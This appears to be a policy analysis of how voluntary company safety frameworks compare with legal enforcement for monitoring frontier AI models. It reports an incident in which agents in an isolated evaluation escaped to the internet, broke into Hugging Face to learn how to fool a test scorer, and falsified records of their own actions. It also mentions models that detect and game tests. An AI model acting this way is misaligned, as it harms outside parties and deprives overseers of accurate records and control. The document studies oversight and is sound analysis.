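# Mandatory and voluntary monitoring of frontier AI models: what enforcement adds to company safety frameworks

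## What monitoring a frontier AI model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and these abilities could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Only a few companies, called developers, train such models. Monitoring a frontier model means repeatedly checking what it can do, how it behaves and how its developer handles it, from training through to everyday use.

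So far, developers have done most of this monitoring themselves, under rules they wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management efforts were still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. What a law can add depends on what can be observed at each stage of a model's development and use, and on who can observe it.

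### From training to public release

Suppose a developer trains a new model, M. M first learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developer can save snapshots of M during training and test each one. It can also log every command M runs and read the reasoning M writes as it works.

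In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described how closely it monitors models, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's software inspects a model's internal activity at every fragment of text the model produces and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. These search the model's actions and any available reasoning for data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. If an alert points to a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false; otherwise the company expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run.

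Outsiders rely on the developer to tell them about its test results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests of an unreleased model, Astra, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on its own scale. A less forthcoming developer could have had the same results and carried on without announcing them, leaving outsiders with little evidence of the risk.

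Inspectors would also depend on whatever records the developer had kept. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the company also recommended saving transcripts of AI agents' actions to write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them afterwards. OpenAI intended these transcripts for its own incident investigations, but an inspector who arrives after an incident would also need records that can't be altered.

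Once M works well enough, the developer's own staff start to use it. This stage, called internal deployment, can last for months or continue after the public gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release to outside users. The company now monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. Such monitoring is justified because M may by this point have access to the developer's code and computers, and to the training of its own successor. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, singles out the danger that a model in heavy use inside an AI company could tamper with how the company trains later models, and with the evidence staff use to judge whether those models are safe.

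The developer holds the logs of all this, and outsiders get access by invitation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, using access the companies gave voluntarily.

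Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some unreleased models and describes how the company monitors their internal use. Anthropic's policy also commits it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic makes that determination itself, so it decides when the 30 days begin.

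With public release the picture opens up, though less than one might think. Anyone can now probe M by using it. Governments may have tested it shortly before: when Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it limited the model to trusted cybersecurity partners at first and took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers also publish test results at this stage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, outside testing and monitoring after launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, put its length at 217 pages and still complained of scores whose meaning he had no way to tell. And the traffic stays with the developer. It can see which accounts ask M for help with an attack and how often the safeguards fail, while an outside researcher sees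 only the answers to her own questions. (If the developer publishes M's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people can run M on their own machines and the developer loses sight of that use as well.)

Monitoring has to continue after release partly because pre-release tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

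### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it does when a model fails. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) broke them down into nine elements, which fall under five headings:

| Part of the framework | Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
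|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Capability levels that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Evaluations | Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| | Set times or intervals for testing | 9 |
| Safeguards | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| | Measures against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Conditions for stopping | When to halt plans for deployment | 9 |
| | When to halt development | 8 |
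| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| | Rules for updating the policy | 12 |

METR counted whether a policy includes an element, not how strong the element is. All twelve companies addressed oversight and revising their policies. Fewer specified when they would stop development, and the fewest committed to testing that avoids underestimating the model's capabilities.

Suppose M's developer followed version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Before M's first release outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations", giving M extra tools and computing power to approximate what others might later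 get it to do. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold as a safety margin. If M reaches it, staff assess how near the critical level is and draw up a response plan, which usually involves tighter security for the weights, further safety training, or closer monitoring of users. They then judge the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, they also need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. If they accept the risk, the developer releases M.

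This procedure is fairly detailed, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The company can accept security below its recommended level if it considers the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. The framework is less strict about internal use. It requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release. For risks from automated AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development.

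Other developers set different conditions for stopping. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when all of them can already make a strong case that their own are safe. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause, because if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace.

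Most of the people who make decisions under a company's safety framework work for that company. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on most risk reports. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

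### Arrangements in order of compulsion

This kind of framework is the mildest of several arrangements that governments and companies have tried or proposed. Most of the cases below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, national and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

1. A company's own framework. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can change it. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026, as models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
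2. A joint pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later.
3. Government testing by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release.
4. A disclosure law. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, obliges large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents.
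5. Compulsory audit. Illinois S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved, makes evaluation by a third party a hard obligation.
6. Approval before release, also known as licensing. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. In spring 2026 the White House considered a process that would hold models back until their developers had proved them safe, but the order it issued in June set up only voluntary access for testers.

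Voluntary monitoring can give officials a closer look at a model than mandatory monitoring does. A voluntary CAISI agreement lets them test a model before its release, while a disclosure law may give them only documents. However, those documents come from every developer the law covers, including those that would never have signed an agreement.

### Duties, information, penalties and orders

Enforcement has four parts, and a regime can have some of them without the rest.

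The duty is what the developer must do. A right to information lets an authority check whether the developer has done it, through reports, documents or inspection. Incident reporting is the most common form. California and Illinois typically give a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A penalty, usually a fine, punishes a breach. A power to order changes lets an authority delay a release, restrict who may use a model or demand better safeguards. The US government used a power of this sort on 12 June 2026, when it blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It acted through export controls, which exist for purposes other than AI safety.

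Suppose a model crosses a threshold during internal use and its developer continues without the safeguards it promised. If the law only imposes a duty, the developer has broken it, but nobody outside the company knows. A right to information lets the authority find out. A penalty makes the developer pay, but perhaps a year later, and the model may have been running all that time. Only an order to change course affects the model while the danger lasts, and the authority can give that order in time only if it gets the information in time.

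S.B. 53 turns a large developer's voluntary commitments into legal obligations. It requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The law lists topics for the framework to address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer decides the substance. If a commitment applies "unless we assess the risk as acceptable", the developer can therefore comply by making that assessment.

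Companies have responded by keeping two sets of documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with the law in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two differ in scope, as the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Anthropic also puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents. Readers therefore have to check which document a promise is in to know whether it binds the developer.

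The European Union combines mandatory and voluntary rules differently. Its AI Act is binding but states frontier developers' duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. California similarly makes outside audits optional but requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

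## What voluntary frameworks have achieved so far

In July 2023, before any of these laws existed, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and publicly reporting what their models could and could not do. The companies intended the commitments to hold until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments are therefore a good first test of how companies act on their promises without enforcement.

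### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. Two of the researchers independently judged each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

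The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain so large a gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are weaker evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, because OpenAI might well have red-teamed its models without it.

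Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They also did badly (34%) on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying bounties. Their best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default.

A company that scored zero for weight security may still have been careful. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish proof. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to score 67%, so the others could probably have said more. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the pledge, since the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance or inform the public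 about it. Almost a year and a half after the first signatures, outsiders often couldn't tell a careful company from one that had done nothing.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 was easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. By that September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and another 13 companies had signalled they would follow by February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Twelve companies had a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six other signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to the same paper, the Chinese developers Alibaba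 and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. The pledge therefore worked well among the largest American developers but less consistently elsewhere.

Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, then graded what the twelve frameworks contain. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Eight companies appear in both this study and the one on the White House commitments:

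| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

Of the other four frameworks, G42's scored 24%, xAI's 16%, Magic's 11% and Naver's 10%. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's, which came third overall.)

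The scores in the second column are lower partly because the benchmark is stricter. Nuclear operators have had decades to work out their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. It is fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most developers could therefore have promised much more by using provisions their peers had already written, though no company has yet tried to carry out all of those provisions at once.

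Vague limits lower many of the scores. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so an outsider who knew every test result might still be unable to tell whether a company had broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

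That seems right, though the grades cover only what companies have written, and a company could do much more or much less in private than it promises in public. More recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the developers' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the European AI Act and nuclear site inspections. Rost describes the commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. This is one analyst's judgement, made when explaining his choice of cases. He included the commitments because, in practice, they govern the most capable AI systems in existence.

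### Promises that companies loosened or missed

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its evaluations, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

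Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In February 2026, after the SaferAI researchers had finished grading, it replaced the policy that had earned the highest score. Anthropic's current promise to delay a model and Google DeepMind's security standard both depend partly on what competitors do, and competition gives each developer a reason to use such a condition. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry.

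OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026, just as its models were reaching the framework's thresholds. Such a rewrite may be sensible, because staff who have spent months testing a model know more about its dangers than whoever wrote the thresholds years earlier. But it also comes just when the old commitments would have begun to constrain the company. Without a record of each change and the reason for it, outsiders struggle to tell an improvement from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found several weakened commitments for which companies had given no clear justification.

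ARI, a policy group that campaigns for mandatory federal standards, asserts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years. The paper doesn't list the cases, so readers need examples from other sources to judge the claim. ARI's observation that no external standard prevented developers from changing their commitments is easier to accept.

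### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 were a much better test of voluntary frameworks than gradings of documents, which can't show whether a company notices trouble and acts on it. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the tests in an environment it had isolated from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. This arrangement is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the isolation and the people who monitor it.

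OpenAI had network controls that limited what the models could reach and a security tool that alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity. It also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had focused them on its employees' use of models for coding rather than on research runs like these.

OpenAI's technical report describes warnings that began about seven weeks before agents (copies of a model working through tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, the security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alarm on 5 July, they found evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of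 an internal service. This time OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some of the weaknesses. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July it announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI began the investigation that identified its own models as suspects only on 19 July, after an alert about activity inside its own systems. Staff came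 to suspect the models a day later. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's monitoring did produce signals, but staff who saw them decided on at least one occasion that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI adds that the reasoning monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

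OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days investigating at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 later joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, but a monitor can't rely on those records being accurate.

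OpenAI did not pay the investigators for their visit, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues praise as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the incident and the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective and whether it had investigated properly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement, and it did remove some context about how it had trained the research model. The investigators could not query that model themselves. To finish in time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

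The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the safeguards and the people behind them failed, and that question matters most for judging self-monitoring.

### Restraint that no regulator ordered

OpenAI's conduct after the break-in is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because each of its decisions set it back against its rivals. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In August it paused other work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. In the same weeks it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown high levels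 of deception, according to Sanger (2026), a journalist who covered the White House's dealings with the companies.

The company also published facts that embarrassed it. Its technical report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts at 37 pages, disclosed that agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own.

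These actions seem to be more than public relations, but they don't clearly show how far a company will restrain itself voluntarily. By late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, so OpenAI made its later decisions knowing it might face legal action. The first pauses also came after its agents had entered someone else's servers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached any customer.

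### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of such disclosures, the Trump administration turned to voluntary promises again. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House has since listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Under its single page of text, each company should set up four layers of control:

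1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

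The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. National Law Review points out that it also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. None of these dates has passed, so the accord has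 no track record yet.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord as flexible, arguing that companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose auditors without waiting for the government to license any. It also argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks its promises, because they are public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

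Sanger says it closely resembles the 2023 commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told him that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order.

The comparison with 2023 is a little too harsh, because the accord provides for an auditor and a board committee that should be told about problems, whereas the earlier pledge made nobody responsible for checking. An auditor with good access might have noticed before July that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not focused on research runs. An auditor would have been less likely to change the decision that on-call staff made during a live alert on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

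The FTC argument is weak because someone would have to show that a company had broken a promise, and the signatories promised "robust" controls. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide what is robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The December dates help a little, because hiring an auditor by the end of the month is a more definite promise than having robust controls. But if the audits stay private, outsiders will again depend on companies' descriptions of what they did. Wang and colleagues wanted to change this by having signatories publish evidence of how they had kept each promise. A new developer that never signed would also have broken no promise, as the Cato Institute concedes.

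### Tasks done well, done badly and never attempted

Voluntary arrangements have worked well for getting large developers to describe their models and write down how they would handle severe risks. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments reported their models' capabilities, though they had a commercial reason to, and 15 reported uses for which their models were unsuitable. Company frameworks also became the starting point for California's law and the European code of practice, both of which would have been much harder to draft if developers hadn't first tried out thresholds and safeguards themselves.

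The frameworks have done much less to give anyone inside a company the authority to challenge its decisions. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Cooperation with government has also been poor, but it has improved. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government's testers direct access to their models. CAISI now has agreements with five developers.

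The frameworks concentrate on dangers that people have already named, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and none of the twelve sets out a process for discovering new kinds. In 2025, for example, it was not obvious that companies should plan for hundreds of agents conspiring to fool a test scorer.

A voluntary pledge does not bind companies that stay out of it, and those that join can still revise their own frameworks. No voluntary arrangement has given an outsider the right to read a developer's records without its consent, or to stop a test that the developer's own staff have decided to continue.

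## What a legal duty changes, and what it can damage

A developer can sincerely commit to its safety framework and still abandon it, because thorough testing takes time that a rival can use to release first. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 with a warning that even developers who fear the technology are afraid to slow down while competitors go ahead. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown and wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

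### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can test its model fully or cut the testing short. The numbers below are illustrative and cover everything the company itself gains or loses, including sales, reputation and any accidents it would have to pay for.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 13 |
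| A cuts testing | A gets 13, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B tests fully, A gets 10 by testing and 13 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by cutting. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had tested. A promise to test doesn't change these numbers, so a company can still break it even when both companies would prefer that everyone kept it.

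Suppose a law makes each developer expect to lose 4 if it cuts testing. A now gets 9 from cutting and 10 from testing if B tests, and 3 from cutting and 5 from testing if B cuts. Testing is therefore the better choice whatever B does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine worth 8 with a 50% chance of detection would be enough, as would a fine worth 40 with a 10% chance.

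In this game, any expected penalty above 3 is enough to make both developers test. At 2.5, A would still cut if it expected B to test, because cutting would yield 10.5 and testing 10. If A expected B to cut, it would test, because testing would yield 5 and cutting 4.5. One developer would probably test while the other cut.

The penalty has to be credible, because even a large fine has an expected value of zero if no inspector could ever justify imposing it. It must also outweigh the gain from cutting, which may be far larger than 3. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and argues that such commitments discourage any pause. A company with commitments that large loses a lot from a month's delay.

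The law also has to cover both firms. If it covers only A, B still cuts testing and gets 13. A tests, because it gets 5 by testing and only 3 by cutting, but it would have had 7 without the law. A law with badly chosen coverage can therefore hurt a developer that obeys it and reward one it leaves out, and the same can happen between countries.

Finally, testing must lower the risk. The table leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason to want the law. If a model can detect a test and behave well only during it, the law may make both developers pay for testing that doesn't protect the public.

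### When other pressures could replace a regulator

Anything that costs a careless developer more than 3 would have the same effect as the fine. If hospitals and banks refused to buy models without a thorough outside audit, for instance, the lost sales could be enough. But customers would have to be able to tell which developer had cut its testing, and to care about harm to others as well as to themselves.

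The developers could also discipline each other, since they release new models repeatedly. A might test for as long as B does and cut testing forever once B cheats. B then gains 3 once by cheating and loses 3 in every later round, so it does better to keep testing if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if A can find out that B cheated, and it fails if the developers think the race will soon be over. Coxon expects the danger to rise sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. A company that expects whoever leads at that point to stay ahead for good has little reason to worry about later rounds.

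Antitrust law is often an obstacle to companies fining one another, because it restricts the penalties that competitors can impose through a joint agreement. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, says that Amodei has proposed an antitrust exemption so that AI companies can coordinate a slowdown. Khan opposes letting the companies police themselves and points out that they are already subject to product liability, negligence and consumer protection law. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies proceed past the initial stage.

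Liability is probably the best substitute for a regulator where harm is limited and a victim can show who caused it. It is much weaker against a catastrophe. As Common Dreams argues, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster larger than its assets. Because a company's losses stop at bankruptcy, liability may not deter it from taking a small chance of causing far greater harm.

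### Effects beyond the penalty

A legal duty applies even to developers that never promised anything. A new start-up would have to comply as soon as it met the law's conditions.

A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments. A company can loosen its own policy with a board vote, but it can escape a statutory duty only by persuading legislators in public to change the law or by breaking it. The protection is weaker under a law like California's, which lets the developer rewrite the rule it is bound by. Even then, a requirement to publish the change would let outsiders object before the next release.

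A legal duty also makes false statements easier to punish, but it adds less here than one might expect because the FTC can already act against deceptive claims. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about their AI. A company can avoid such a case by staying silent or vague, but a duty to report specific facts removes that option.

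### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

The game implies that voluntary codes without penalties will do little. The best-studied test of that prediction comes from the chemical industry. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American public came to distrust chemical companies in general. In 1989 their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

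In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with that of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. In the simpler statistical models, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence in any of the models that membership sped up improvement.

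Later research used better methods to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction on average and, in some of its statistical models, an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size.

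The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. Both estimates, though far apart, suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so companies had a selfish reason to learn from each other about accidents. If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary frameworks should work better against dangers to the developer itself, such as a model that sabotages the developer's systems, than against dangers to outsiders.

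Adding auditors did not obviously help. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The result is still a reason for caution about the White House accord, which also relies on auditors without penalties.

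A code can improve an industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the chemical industry formed its self-regulatory body, one company's accident did less harm to the others. This helps the companies, but if pollution stays the same, it also weakens one of the pressures to reduce it.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Every American chemical plant was subject to environmental law whether or not its owner had joined, so the studies compare a voluntary code with no code, and don't directly measure what a binding rule would add. AI also has far fewer companies, which should make cooperation easier, but it has no equivalent of the emissions data that US law required the plants to report. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. If a voluntary AI code fails in the same way, outsiders may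 be unable to tell.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

American nuclear companies did better. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from across the industry to inspect each plant. The chief executive of the plant's owner hears the results in person.

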